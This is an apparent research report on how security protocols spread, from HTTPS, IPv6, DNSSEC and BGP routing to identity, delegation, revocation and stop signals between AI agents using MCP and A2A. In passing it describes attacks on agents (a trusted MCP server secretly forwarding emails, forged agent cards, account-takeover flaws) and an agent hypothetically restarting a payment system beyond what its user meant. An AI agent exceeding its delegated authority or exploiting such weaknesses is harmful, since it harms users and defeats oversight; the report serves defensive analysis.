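Many of the remaining sites are hard to convert. Home and office networks often use the same private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, so no issuer can verify a single owner and grant a certificate. Other sites could switch easily, but their owners haven't given it any attention. Adoption had largely levelled off by 2020, which is why Thompson and colleagues argued that doing nothing would leave the risk in place indefinitely.

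Chrome now sets deadlines for the certificate system too. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that the browser intends to stop trusting one common type of key used by certificate issuers from 15 March 2027, as part of a move towards encryption that can resist quantum computers. Any site whose certificate depends on such a key must replace the certificate, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning.

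### IPv6 and the price of incompatibility

IPv6, a standard since 1998, was designed to replace IPv4, an internet addressing system with room for only about 4.3 billion addresses. A device that has only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to run both and gained little from IPv6. Bucknall and colleagues blame this incompatibility for the slow transition.

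About half of Google's users reached its services over IPv6 by April 2026 (Michaelson, 2026, *Google hits 50% IPv6*). CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that IPv6 was also available on more than half of the website hosts measured. Much of that availability depends on large hosting and cloud companies, which can turn on IPv6 for many customers at once.

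China has gone further through national planning. *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* ("China's active IPv6 users reach 869 million"; Gong, 2026) reports that the share of Chinese internet users with active IPv6 rose from 49% to 77% during the five-year plan that ended in December 2025. Yet IPv6 carried only about 35% of traffic in June 2026. A connection uses IPv6 only if the user, the service and the networks between them all support it, so user counts alone overstate adoption.

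### Signed domain records

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory's entries so that a computer can detect a forged one. A key for the whole directory authenticates the key for .com, which authenticates the key for example.com. A domain's owner and its users benefit only if the owner signs the entries and the users' software checks the signatures.

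In 2006, Ozment and Schechter expected a combination of mandates, subsidies and bundling to get DNSSEC widely adopted among those who would benefit, though they weren't sure how fast. The US government was considering requiring it for some of its agencies and was paying for free software. DNSSEC could also solve the problem of unsigned messages, because a domain could publish a signed statement that it always authenticates itself. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues still put adoption in single-digit percentages, partly because of collective action problems.

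The incentives to adopt DNSSEC were weak from the start. Ozment and Schechter noted that attackers had easier targets than the DNS, and that signing could double or triple the bandwidth needed to run a domain such as .com. The spread of HTTPS probably weakened the incentives further. If a forged DNS entry sends a browser to the wrong address, the browser will usually detect that the impostor has no valid certificate, much as radar does some of what V2V was meant to do.

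DNSSEC can also leave its adopters worse off when signatures are faulty. Software that checks signatures rejects the faulty ones and can't reach the site, but software that ignores them still can. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) lists faulty DNSSEC signatures in Germany among the notable internet disruptions of the second quarter of 2026.

### Securing part of the internet's routing

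The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. BGP doesn't check whether these announcements are true, so a network can attract traffic meant for another, by mistake or on purpose.

Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements from anyone else. RPKI leaves BGP's messages unchanged, and a network can benefit from checking announcements even if others along the route don't. Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI recently reached about 50% coverage, after organisational obstacles slowed its adoption.

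RPKI checks only the network at the end of a route. Path validation would check every step, but a route counts as secure only if every network on it takes part. If a random half of all networks adopted path validation, a route through four networks would be secure about 6% of the time.

*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) examines how much security path validation would add if RPKI's checks were already in place everywhere. It simulates an attacker that falsely claims a direct link to its victim, using a 2012 map of 39,056 networks. With RPKI alone, at least 60% of networks on average still sent their traffic to the right place. RPKI forces the attacker to appear one step further away than the real destination, and networks tend to prefer short routes, so it limits this attack even though it wasn't designed to stop it.

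How much extra benefit path validation brings depends on how networks rank security against other concerns. The table combines a survey of 100 network operators with the best possible result under each ranking, regardless of which networks adopt path validation.

| Rank of security when choosing a route | Operators who would choose it | Most networks that could stay on the right route | Largest gain over RPKI alone |
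|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | about 100% | about 40 points |
| Second, after cost | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Third, after cost and length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

(The other operators didn't answer.) Under the most popular ranking, path validation protects at most another 15% of networks, and Lychev and colleagues expected less from any realistic deployment.

Networks that adopt secure routing must keep accepting insecure routes, or they would lose contact with networks that haven't adopted it. An attacker can exploit this by offering a false route that looks cheaper or shorter than the secure one, which Lychev and colleagues call a protocol downgrade attack. In one of their examples, a web-hosting company pays for a secure route to a large network, then switches to a false route through a neighbour that carries its traffic for free.

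Traffic to the largest networks is the hardest to protect. Most other networks pay to reach them, so they readily choose a false route that is free. When one of the largest networks is the victim and security ranks second or third among the criteria for choosing routes, about 80% of networks would choose the false route no matter which networks had adopted the security protocol. Earlier proposals called for the largest networks to adopt first, but Lychev and colleagues recommend starting with the tier below.

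Partial adoption can even do harm. In the simulations, some attacks succeeded against networks that would have escaped them if nobody had adopted path validation, though adoption more often protected networks. If neighbouring networks rank security differently, a brief link failure can also leave traffic stuck on an unintended route after the link is repaired. Lychev and colleagues proved that this can't happen in their model if all networks give security the same rank.

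These results come from a simplified model of how networks choose routes, although the main patterns held when the researchers added more than 550,000 possible links to the map. In the model, path validation worked very well in large partial deployments when adopters put security first, but most operators who answered the survey were unwilling to do that, at least while many other networks remained insecure.

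### What the successes had in common

| Protocol | First adopter's gain | Who paid | Works alongside older equipment? | What changed the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Protection from any aircraft with a suitable transponder | Aircraft operators | Yes | A fatal collision, then a US mandate |
| SSH | Nearly the full benefit within one organisation | Each organisation | Yes, though each server needs new software | An easy replacement for telnet |
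| HTTPS | Secure connections with visitors whose browsers support it | Websites, until free certificates arrived | Yes | Free certificates, browser warnings and a federal rule |
| RPKI | Rejection of some false routes | Network operators | Yes | Gradual growth |
| IPv6 | Little while IPv4 addresses were plentiful | Early adopters, who had to run both systems | Only if the adopter keeps IPv4 too | Large providers and national plans |
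| DNSSEC | Little, because few others signed or checked | Domain operators, with some public subsidy | Yes | Nothing so far |

TCAS, SSH and HTTPS all gave their first adopters a real benefit, because the other side already had what it needed or belonged to the same organisation. DNSSEC, path validation and V2V did not. An early benefit seems close to necessary for a protocol to spread without a mandate, but it isn't sufficient. For most websites, the benefit of HTTPS was too small to justify the trouble until certificates became free.

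All three also let adopters communicate with non-adopters. IPv6 adopters could do so only by paying to run two systems. DNSSEC adopters could do so easily, so incompatibility doesn't explain why DNSSEC failed to spread. Compatibility also weakens security because an attacker can often choose the older, weaker option, as happened with both HTTPS and secure routing. Chrome became strict about HTTP only recently, when few sites still depended on it.

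TCAS and HTTPS became nearly universal partly because someone could exclude or penalise those who refused to adopt them. Regulators could bar aircraft without TCAS from their airspace, and a few browser makers could warn visitors away from websites without HTTPS. SSH didn't require anyone to have such power over the whole internet, because each organisation could make its own staff use it. Nobody has yet used comparable power to make DNSSEC or path validation universal, and the American regulator that could have required V2V withdrew its rule.

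## Which safety measures between AI agents depend on wide adoption?

A company can guard against some of its agents' mistakes without anyone else's help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: an oversight layer, which flags an agent's risky actions so that a person can step in, and a rollback mechanism, which undoes an action.

Five other kinds of measure depend on outsiders to some degree: verified identity, credentials that carry a user's authority from one agent to the next, shared misbehaviour reports and the revocation of credentials, stop signals, and agreed limits on conduct. Reid and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent a failure, limit its damage, or test whether other controls work from those that the rest need, such as identity and shared logs. Their framework also identifies who can put each control in place. On the open internet,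 these are often volunteers, so coverage of the agent population is "incomplete by construction".

### Handing a task to an unfamiliar agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) shows how much one agent can establish about another today. Suppose an engineer tells an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to find out why an online shop's checkout has slowed down and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator needs help from another company's specialist agent. This example is adapted from *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents. The handover follows the sequence in Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026).

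1. The specialist's operator publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send it work, and how to log in.
2. The orchestrator downloads the card.
3. If the operator has signed the card, the orchestrator can check the signature. It puts the card's contents into a standard form and uses the operator's public key to test whether the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has altered the contents.
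4. The orchestrator logs in with a credential that it obtained outside A2A. The 2025 version of A2A already required the receiving side to authenticate every request.
5. The orchestrator sends a message describing the work. The specialist opens a task, gives it an ID, and reports its state, such as working, completed or failed. It can also pause to request information or permission.
6. The specialist returns the result.

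The third step is optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for an agent-building toolkit, treats signing a card and checking its signature as separate choices. If cards aren't signed and checked, an attacker can substitute a false card that sends the orchestrator's requests to another machine, removes the login requirement, or advertises skills the specialist lacks.

Even a properly signed card doesn't show that the specialist is competent. The operator writes the card's list of skills, and A2A doesn't test them. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes a listed skill as "largely a descriptive concept", something the agent is likely to succeed at.

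The signature also doesn't show that the specialist is honest. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* explains that signing protects the card from tampering, but the orchestrator must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. It can't base that decision on inspecting the specialist, because A2A doesn't reveal an agent's model, memory, tools or plans.

The protocol also can't establish whether the specialist is acting within the engineer's wishes. An A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the specialist has to infer it from ordinary text. It might take "fix it if that is safe" as permission to restart the payment system during the busiest hour. AGNTCY notes that A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation but lets each agent's operator decide what the check allows.

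### Verified identity

A signature is more useful if it leads to someone accountable for the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for confirming the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. They compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to its driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when, for example, a victim takes legal action.

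An agent sends a signed ID, and the other party checks the signature and who issued the ID. This makes it harder to impersonate another agent or do harm anonymously. An ordinary login identifies an agent to only one service, so it can't show that the same agent has caused trouble at several others.

Researchers proposed fuller IDs before A2A existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested an "agent card" with test results and past incidents. A2A cards don't have to include either. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate ID for each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that investigators would know where to start after an incident.

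The technology for agent IDs now exists, but there is no widely trusted issuer. AGNTCY has released a signed badge that contains an agent's card, which other organisations can verify without a prior relationship. The badge shows who published the agent's details, but the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. Reid and colleagues compare the lack of a widely trusted issuer to the gap that Let's Encrypt filled for HTTPS. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, so people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer.

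An ID could also carry certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent can use or how closely a person supervises it. These would address competence and honesty more directly, but only if the certifier does its job. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than those without its certificate.

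Verified identity only works when both agents in an interaction support it, so if a share p of agents can both present and check IDs, it covers p² of interactions. Coverage will be lower if rival ID systems don't recognise each other. Chan and colleagues think such incompatibility could suit a dominant company that wants to shut out competitors.

### Authority lost after two handovers

Knowing who runs the specialist doesn't show who wanted it to act. At the first handover in the checkout example, the orchestrator might shorten the engineer's request to "get the payment service working again". At the second, the specialist logs in with its own credential to a tool server, the software that controls the shop's systems, and tells it to restart the payment service.

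The server can confirm that the request came from the specialist, but not that an engineer started the task or wanted a fix only if it was safe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which the final action is authenticated but no longer linked to what the user authorised.

Some agents impersonate their users, for example by operating a website through the user's browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) objects that the website then can't distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. It recommends an on-behalf-of token, a credential that identifies both user and agent. To get one, according to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token with the two identities in separate fields.

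Such a token can list a chain of agents, but the list doesn't limit what each one may do. The orchestrator may need access to every service in the shop, while the specialist needs to restart only one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing the authority at each step. It also points out that two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. An agent that may read documents and send email can send confidential documents to a stranger.

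Narrowing authority is difficult because changing a signed token invalidates its signature. *AIP* (2026) explains that with one common format, the orchestrator can't reduce the specialist's authority without creating a new token, which breaks the cryptographic link to the original. An existing standard lets an authorisation server exchange one token for another, but *HDP* (2026) notes that this works only while the server is reachable. *HDP* instead proposes a single token that each agent adds an entry to, so the final recipient can verify the whole history offline.

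These designs are still proposals. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable chain of delegation. By November, researchers were testing the idea on a small scale. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) used a four-party reimbursement process in A2A, with one mechanism to identify the current caller and another to carry the authority.

A2A lets the specialist pause its task and request authorisation if it lacks permission to restart the service. The orchestrator can pause too and pass the request to the engineer, who can compare the proposed action with the original instruction. Ghumare adds that the resulting credential should reach the specialist by a separate route so that the agents in between can't read it.

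But A2A doesn't define what the engineer's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to cancel it. AGNTCY has sketched a credential that would tie the approval to one task, one action and one service, but doesn't issue it yet.

In the checkout example, the orchestrator, the specialist and the tool server would all have to support the same format, so coverage is p³.

### Misbehaviour reports and revocation

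An agent can behave badly long after it has obtained a valid credential. The agents it deals with could send its ID and a description of what it did to a shared reputation pool, whose operator would filter out false reports. Chan and colleagues argue that agents' reports could be valuable. A company whose agent passes on malicious instructions can't see the harm to the recipient, and if an agent runs on its owner's computer, the parties it deals with may be the only ones who notice a problem.

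In 2025, Chan and colleagues found that existing incident programmes collected reports only from people, not from agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. Reid and colleagues say that a reputation system for agents must stop one party from creating many agents to praise itself. It must also correct for language models' tendency to weigh praise more heavily than criticism when they summarise reports. They found no deployed system that does either.

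Revocation lets others act on a warning. The issuer announces that a credential is no longer valid, and anyone who checks can refuse it. Revocation is useful for honest agents too. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000, then realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

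Issuers can already cancel credentials, but Reid and colleagues see no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been cancelled, unless a central provider stays in contact with them all. Decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly. If a credential lasts 24 hours and the issuer cancels it at a random moment, the agent can keep using it for another 12 hours on average. A one-hour credential cuts that to 30 minutes but needs renewing 24 times as often. Reid and colleagues think frequent renewal works poorly for long-running agents.

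Reporting other agents' conduct does little good until enough agents do it. For tampered tools, reports from a few agents can be enough if the directory's operator can verify a single report. Checking for revoked credentials protects the agent that does it, even if no other agent does, provided the issuer publishes its revocations.

### Stop signals

A task already under way may need a direct order to stop, and A2A specifies one for a single task. The orchestrator sends a cancellation with the task's ID, and the specialist checks that the sender has the right to cancel it, because otherwise anyone could halt a competitor's work.

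The cancellation order may not reach every agent involved, because A2A governs only the exchange between the orchestrator and the specialist. If the specialist has given part of the work to a third agent, the specialist has to send that agent its own cancellation, and the orchestrator may not be able to tell whether it did.

A failure that spreads across several platforms would call for a broader halt, which Reid and colleagues model on the circuit breakers that suspend trading on stock exchanges. Such a halt is still only a proposal, because no standards body has brought the operators of agent platforms together to design one, and an operator that triggered it might be legally liable for the interruption.

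Suppose a task has passed down a line of five agents, and the stop signal follows the same path. The fifth agent receives and obeys the signal only if all five support it. If each agent independently supports it with probability p, the chance of that is p⁵. The agents furthest down the line are therefore the hardest to stop, and they are often the ones using the tools.

### Agreed limits on conduct

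Agents can also do harm together even when each behaves reasonably. Suppose 1,000 agents use a service that can handle 4,000 requests a minute. Each would finish its work fastest by sending ten requests a minute, but they have agreed to send two. If a fraction p of the agents keep to the agreement, the total is 10,000 − 8,000p requests a minute, so the service stays within its limit only if at least 75% of them do.

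Even that may be too optimistic, because agents that ignore the limit can use the capacity that the rest leave free. If 950 of the 1,000 agents send two requests each and the other 50 raise theirs to 50 each, the total is 4,400 and the service is overloaded again. A voluntary limit is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like the filter against malicious instructions.

Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint doesn't work, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. They cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or another renewable resource. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used it up in most rounds, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy. Reid and colleagues recommend that whoever runs the shared environment enforce limits through prices, quotas or rationing.

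A limit on AI systems can start as a published request, with nobody checking whether it's followed. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. Flanagan explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026) that the group isn't trying to enforce these preferences or identify the software that visits a website.

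### What partial adoption achieves

The table gives the value of each curve at three adoption shares, assuming agents meet at random. The figures for conduct reports use the earlier example of a record that needs five reports from twenty encounters.

| Measure | Curve | 10% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Pairwise, p² | 1% | 25% | 90% |
| User's authority across three parties | p³ | 0.1% | 13% | 86% |
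| Enough reports about a stranger's conduct | Threshold | 4% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Checks for revoked credentials | Own-benefit, p | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Stop signal reaching the fifth agent | p⁵ | 0.001% | 3% | 77% |
| Voluntary request limit | Threshold at 75% | Overload | Overload | Service copes, if the rest don't send more |

If agents pass a stop signal from one to the next, almost one signal in four would fail to reach the fifth agent even at 95% adoption. A reputation pool could work well at half that level of adoption, as long as its reports are honest and anyone can read them. If only members can read them, the pool protects at most half of all encounters at 50% adoption.

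### Helping the first adopter

Several of these measures become easier to start if a website or tool server does the checking. Suppose the websites that receive half of all agents' visits start checking IDs and offer faster access to agents that have one. The first agent to get an ID then benefits on half its visits. If 10% of agents have IDs, the checks cover 5% of visits instead of the 1% in the table. Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to be crucial to the spread of identity binding, because it can reassure their customers and protect them from fake accounts.

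A second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is developing the necessary check, a cryptographic way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. Another draft standard would reduce the work of dealing with new partners. According to AGNTCY, a company may now have to register each of its agents separately with each partner. Ten agents and twenty partners would require 200 registrations. Under the draft, each agent has a web address where any partner can find its details and public key, so ten addresses are enough. The authorisation rules for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, already recommend this approach where no earlier registration exists.

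A tool server can also protect a user's authority before every agent supports a new credential. AGNTCY already offers a rule that blocks a chosen action until a person approves it, and the shop could apply this rule to restarting its payment service. The approver would see which agent had requested the restart and which tool it would use. They might not see the engineer's original instruction, which is why AGNTCY wants to connect the rule to A2A's system for passing requests back up the chain of agents.

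The same server can make revocation and stop signals more reliable. AGNTCY's software checks the rules each time an agent uses a tool, so a change can take effect on the next attempt. If the shop withdraws the specialist's access, the specialist can't restart anything, even if the orchestrator never forwards a stop signal. Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, which a service could close during an attack while people kept using the ordinary website.

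Reports are harder to redesign. A company can keep its own records of the agents it has dealt with, but those records won't help with unfamiliar agents. A large marketplace might handle enough transactions to build a useful record by itself.

These changes mainly protect whoever controls the website or server. Two agents that deal directly with each other have no third-party service to check them, so they still need a measure that both support.

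Request limits show why identity matters to the other measures. A service can refuse any requests above two a minute, which protects it from the first day without relying on agents' restraint. But someone who runs five agents gets five times the allowance unless the service can tell that the agents have the same owner. The service could reserve the full allowance for agents with a verified owner, but that would slow down honest people who host their own agents and have no trusted issuer to verify them.

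## How far have agent protocols been adopted, and has security kept up?

Verified identity and the other measures between agents need common protocols to build on. MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, have both spread quickly. They spread before their security features were complete, so their designers have had to fix them while people were already using them.

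### What the adoption figures count

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. The usual adoption figures count quite different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 73,338 MCP servers | February 2026 | Possible servers in public code collections and directories |
| 19,388 MCP servers | February 2026 | Possible servers that passed basic checks |
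| 7,973 MCP servers | Published in May 2026 | Servers that responded correctly over the internet |
| 99 million MCP installations | 30 days to early December 2026 | Downloads of server software from two public sites |
| More than 150 A2A supporters | April 2026 | Organisations that back the standard |

An MCP server is a small program that offers agents one or more tools, such as a way to search a calendar. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) started with 73,338 possible servers. About a quarter were left after Stein removed duplicates, projects that no other user had marked as a favourite, and entries that turned out to be documentation or unrelated code. Bucknall and colleagues compare the larger figure with the growth of the internet, which took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. The smaller figure makes a fairer comparison, though it still shows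 MCP spreading much faster than the internet did.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted only remote servers, which agents reach over the internet. Its method would miss servers that run on a user's own computer or inside a company's private network.

Download counts measure installations rather than use. Installing a server on ten temporary machines can count as ten downloads, while a remote server that handles a million requests may add none. Stein counted 78 million downloads up to February 2026 but warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* attributes 65% of the December figure to ten packages, but it has installation data for only 24,806 of the 78,140 servers it lists.

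A2A had more than 50 supporters when it launched. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon have since built it into their cloud services. It also reports live use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. It doesn't give the number of agents or tasks involved, or how many of the 11,175 possible pairs among 150 organisations exchange work through A2A. The count would also include a company that used A2A only between its own agents.

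Lists of supporters may be a poor guide to how widely a protocol is used. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, compared downloads and programming activity in November 2026 and found that the most heavily announced protocols were often not the most widely used. In October, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* reported that most companies were still experimenting with their own agent systems, although some already ran them at scale.

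None of these figures is the adoption share p. To calculate p, we would need to know the total number of agents and, for measures between companies, how often agents from different companies interact.

### Why tool connections spread first

Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connection for each combination of agent and tool, so linking five agents to 20 tools could take 100 connections. With MCP, each agent and each tool needs to support the common format only once, which takes 25 implementations.

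A developer can get some of this benefit without waiting for anyone else, because the agent and the server can run on the same computer. The developer then controls both ends of the connection, much as an organisation did with SSH. In the tipping model, this means MCP can be worth adopting even when no other company uses it.

The owner of a service doesn't have to cooperate either. Stein cites an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar, published in December 2024, a few weeks after MCP's launch. Anthropic added calendar tools to its own chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August. By then OpenAI had also adopted MCP, which made writing new servers more attractive.

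A2A can be useful within one company, but its main purpose is to connect agents from different organisations, which requires a partner that also uses it. Early adopters have even less reason to add safety features. Adding a login doesn't help a calendar tool search a calendar, and a developer who runs the tool privately has no strangers to keep out.

The ease of publishing servers also created risks. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that gained users' trust over 15 versions. Its author then added a hidden function that copied their emails to an outside server.

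### Adding authorisation to MCP

MCP's first specification did not require remote servers to check who was connecting. Zhou and colleagues say this is because MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where the user already trusts both.

The March 2025 version introduced authorisation through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to their account on another service. Authorisation remained optional, but servers that used it over the web had to use OAuth. A June revision added a check that a credential was meant for the server receiving it.

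OAuth requires a server to know which application is asking for access and where to send the user's approval. Developers traditionally register each application by hand with each server, which becomes impractical with thousands of servers. The March version therefore recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself automatically with a server it has never dealt with.

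Automatic registration is convenient, but the server must check the information an unknown application provides. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to pose as a familiar application and receive access that the user meant to give the real one. Bucknall and colleagues explain that many server developers lacked the expertise to implement registration correctly.

Of the 7,973 remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 41% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the unprotected servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one that its owner had meant to keep internal exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

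They then looked for flaws in the OAuth servers. Of these 2,428 servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. Removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test left 119. All 119 had at least one security flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in dynamic registration. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account.

The 96.6% rate of registration flaws may not hold for MCP servers in general. The researchers selected only servers that supported dynamic registration, and they had to exclude 316 with strict company access controls, which may have been better protected than the rest. Still, a flaw in nearly every server tested suggests that dynamic registration was hard to use safely, and not just that a few developers were careless.

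In November 2025, MCP's designers changed the preferred method to one in which servers look up an application's details at a web address. The study came out six months later, so it probably didn't prompt the change, though it supports the reasons for it.

The new specification kept dynamic registration as a fallback for older software. If half of all applications and half of all servers support the new method, and they connect at random, only a quarter of connections can use it. A server that switched off dynamic registration would then lose the half of its applications that don't support the new method. But if the server leaves it on, an attacker can keep using it, as with other protocols that fall back to a weaker option.

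### Who should prevent an unsafe launch?

MCP's designers had less room to compromise in a dispute that began in April 2026 over local servers, which run on the user's own computer. To start a local server, an application reads a command from a settings file and passes it unchecked to the operating system. The security company OX Security warned that anyone able to change the settings could make the computer run other software. The official MCP development kits contain this launch process, so programs built with them also use it.

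One proposed fix would have restricted applications to starting verified servers, each with a published description called a manifest. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy, and that each application's developer was responsible for adding safeguards. A later update to MCP's security policy clarified this position.

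Anthropic's answer makes sense for programmers who write the settings and know what each command does, but it works less well for people who install a server by copying settings from elsewhere. The problems with dynamic registration suggest that many developers will make mistakes if they each have to build their own safeguard. A change to the official kits could protect everyone who updates them.

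But the proposed repair would have stopped every existing local server from starting in the usual way. Server authors would have had to publish manifests, and application developers would have had to enforce them. If preparing a manifest takes two hours, 1,000 servers need 2,000 hours of work, while 19,388 servers need nearly 39,000, or more than 20 years of one person's working time. (The two hours are invented, and not all of these servers run locally.)

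AI could reduce this effort. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the MCP servers created in February 2026, and a coding agent could probably write most manifests too. But somebody would still have to publish each update, and users would lose access to any server whose author no longer maintained it.

### A2A breaks with its earlier versions

A2A's designers accepted an incompatible change in version 1.0, which they completed around March 2026. The new version renamed the protocol's operations and changed how software recognises different kinds of message. It also changed simple labels, so a program written for version 0.3 might wait for the word "completed" while version 1.0 uses a longer label. Ghumare writes that version 1.0 broke every program that read version 0.3 messages.

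The official development kits ease the transition with a compatibility mode that handles both versions. But the project maintains kits for six programming languages, and they didn't all change at once. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 in July, four months after the specification was complete.

Until every agent has upgraded, an upgraded agent can work with an older one only if it still supports the old version. The first developers to upgrade their agents therefore have to maintain and test both versions, as early users of IPv6 did.

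In return, A2A gained a more reliable way to sign agent cards, the files in which operators describe their agents. Version 0.3 already had a place for a signature. But software can write the same card in several equivalent forms, for example by listing its fields in a different order, and a signature for one form won't match another. Version 1.0 specifies a single form, so the signer and the checker use the same text.

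The break was probably easier because it came about a year after A2A's launch, when many companies were still experimenting. Once thousands of companies depend on each other's agents, a similar change will require many more of them to run two versions, and for longer.

### Where standards agree and where they compete

According to Edwards, developers had largely settled by December 2026 on MCP for tool access and A2A for communication between agents. Both protocols now belong to the same foundation, whose maintainers are working on ways to use them together. There are still many competing approaches to identity and delegation, with no clear winner.

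Edwards runs two companies with an interest in agent identity, but developers of the main protocols say much the same. At the Agentic AI Foundation's roundtable in Amsterdam, participants from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the software company Solo.io repeatedly named identity as the biggest unsolved problem. Existing access systems suit people, who typically go through slow approval and then keep broad access for a long time. Agents need narrow permissions that can be granted quickly and revoked easily. MCP still relies on OAuth, which follows the human pattern.

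The participants noted that A2A was building identity in more directly, though a signed card still doesn't show whether its signer is trustworthy.

Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare supports, is the identity system with the most downloads. Edwards points out that it lets a website identify the agent making a request, but not the person the agent represents or what that person has authorised. This narrow scope may have helped it spread, because a website can use it without understanding a chain of delegation.

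Competition between identity systems can limit how often agents can verify each other, even when total adoption is high. Suppose 60% of agents have a verified identity. If they all use one system, both agents can verify each other in 36% of random encounters. If they split equally between three incompatible systems, that falls to 12%.

The number of protocol names makes the field look more divided than it is. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists three different protocols called ACP. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol overlaps with A2A, which IBM now also supports. The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to programming software. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases. Most companies could use all three.

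Competition is more serious over discovery, which is how agents find each other and the tools they need. A2A has no standard registry, so large users have to build or buy one. People from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, launched a specification called Agentic Resource Discovery in the summer of 2026, and the AGNTCY project offers its own approach. Branscombe notes that whoever controls discovery can influence which services are easy to find. So companies have a commercial reason to promote their own system.

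Governments and formal standards bodies could bring the protocols closer together or add competing ones. The US standards agency NIST has started an initiative on agent standards that includes a paper on identity and authorisation. The UN's telecommunications agency and a Chinese government-backed research academy are also developing standards for agents.

On 7 December 2026, Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and the document-software company Notion launched another effort, Interoperable Context (2026). They want to let customers move "context", such as instructions, documents and reusable skills, from one company's agent to another's. They promise to adopt and extend existing standards, including MCP, and to develop new ones only where none exist. Keeping that promise should limit fragmentation.

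Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not among the alliance's founding members. 葉 (2026), in *輝達聯手微軟與OpenAI 組聯盟制定AI代理資料標準* ("Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI form an alliance to set data standards for AI agents"), cites Bloomberg's view that success depends on getting such companies to join. A customer could still benefit early, because it can reuse its own instructions in a second agent even if no other business does the same.

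The founding letter contains no commitments on agent identity, credentials or revocation. It says some information, such as conversation histories, may need to stay private, but it is mainly about making information easier to move. Nvidia has separately released OpenShell, a secure environment for running agents, which a company can use to restrict its own agents without an agreement with other companies.

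### Is a security deficit building up?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that if designers neglect security early on, agent protocols risk building up a security deficit, in which weaknesses accumulate and become harder to fix as adoption grows. They reason that once many people use one version of a protocol, moving them all to a safer one becomes a coordination problem. They point to the slow spread of HTTPS and other secure internet protocols, and expect the difficulties for agents to be at least as great.

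They say they haven't shown that MCP already has such a deficit. They argue only that the conditions for one exist, and they call for studies to measure it.

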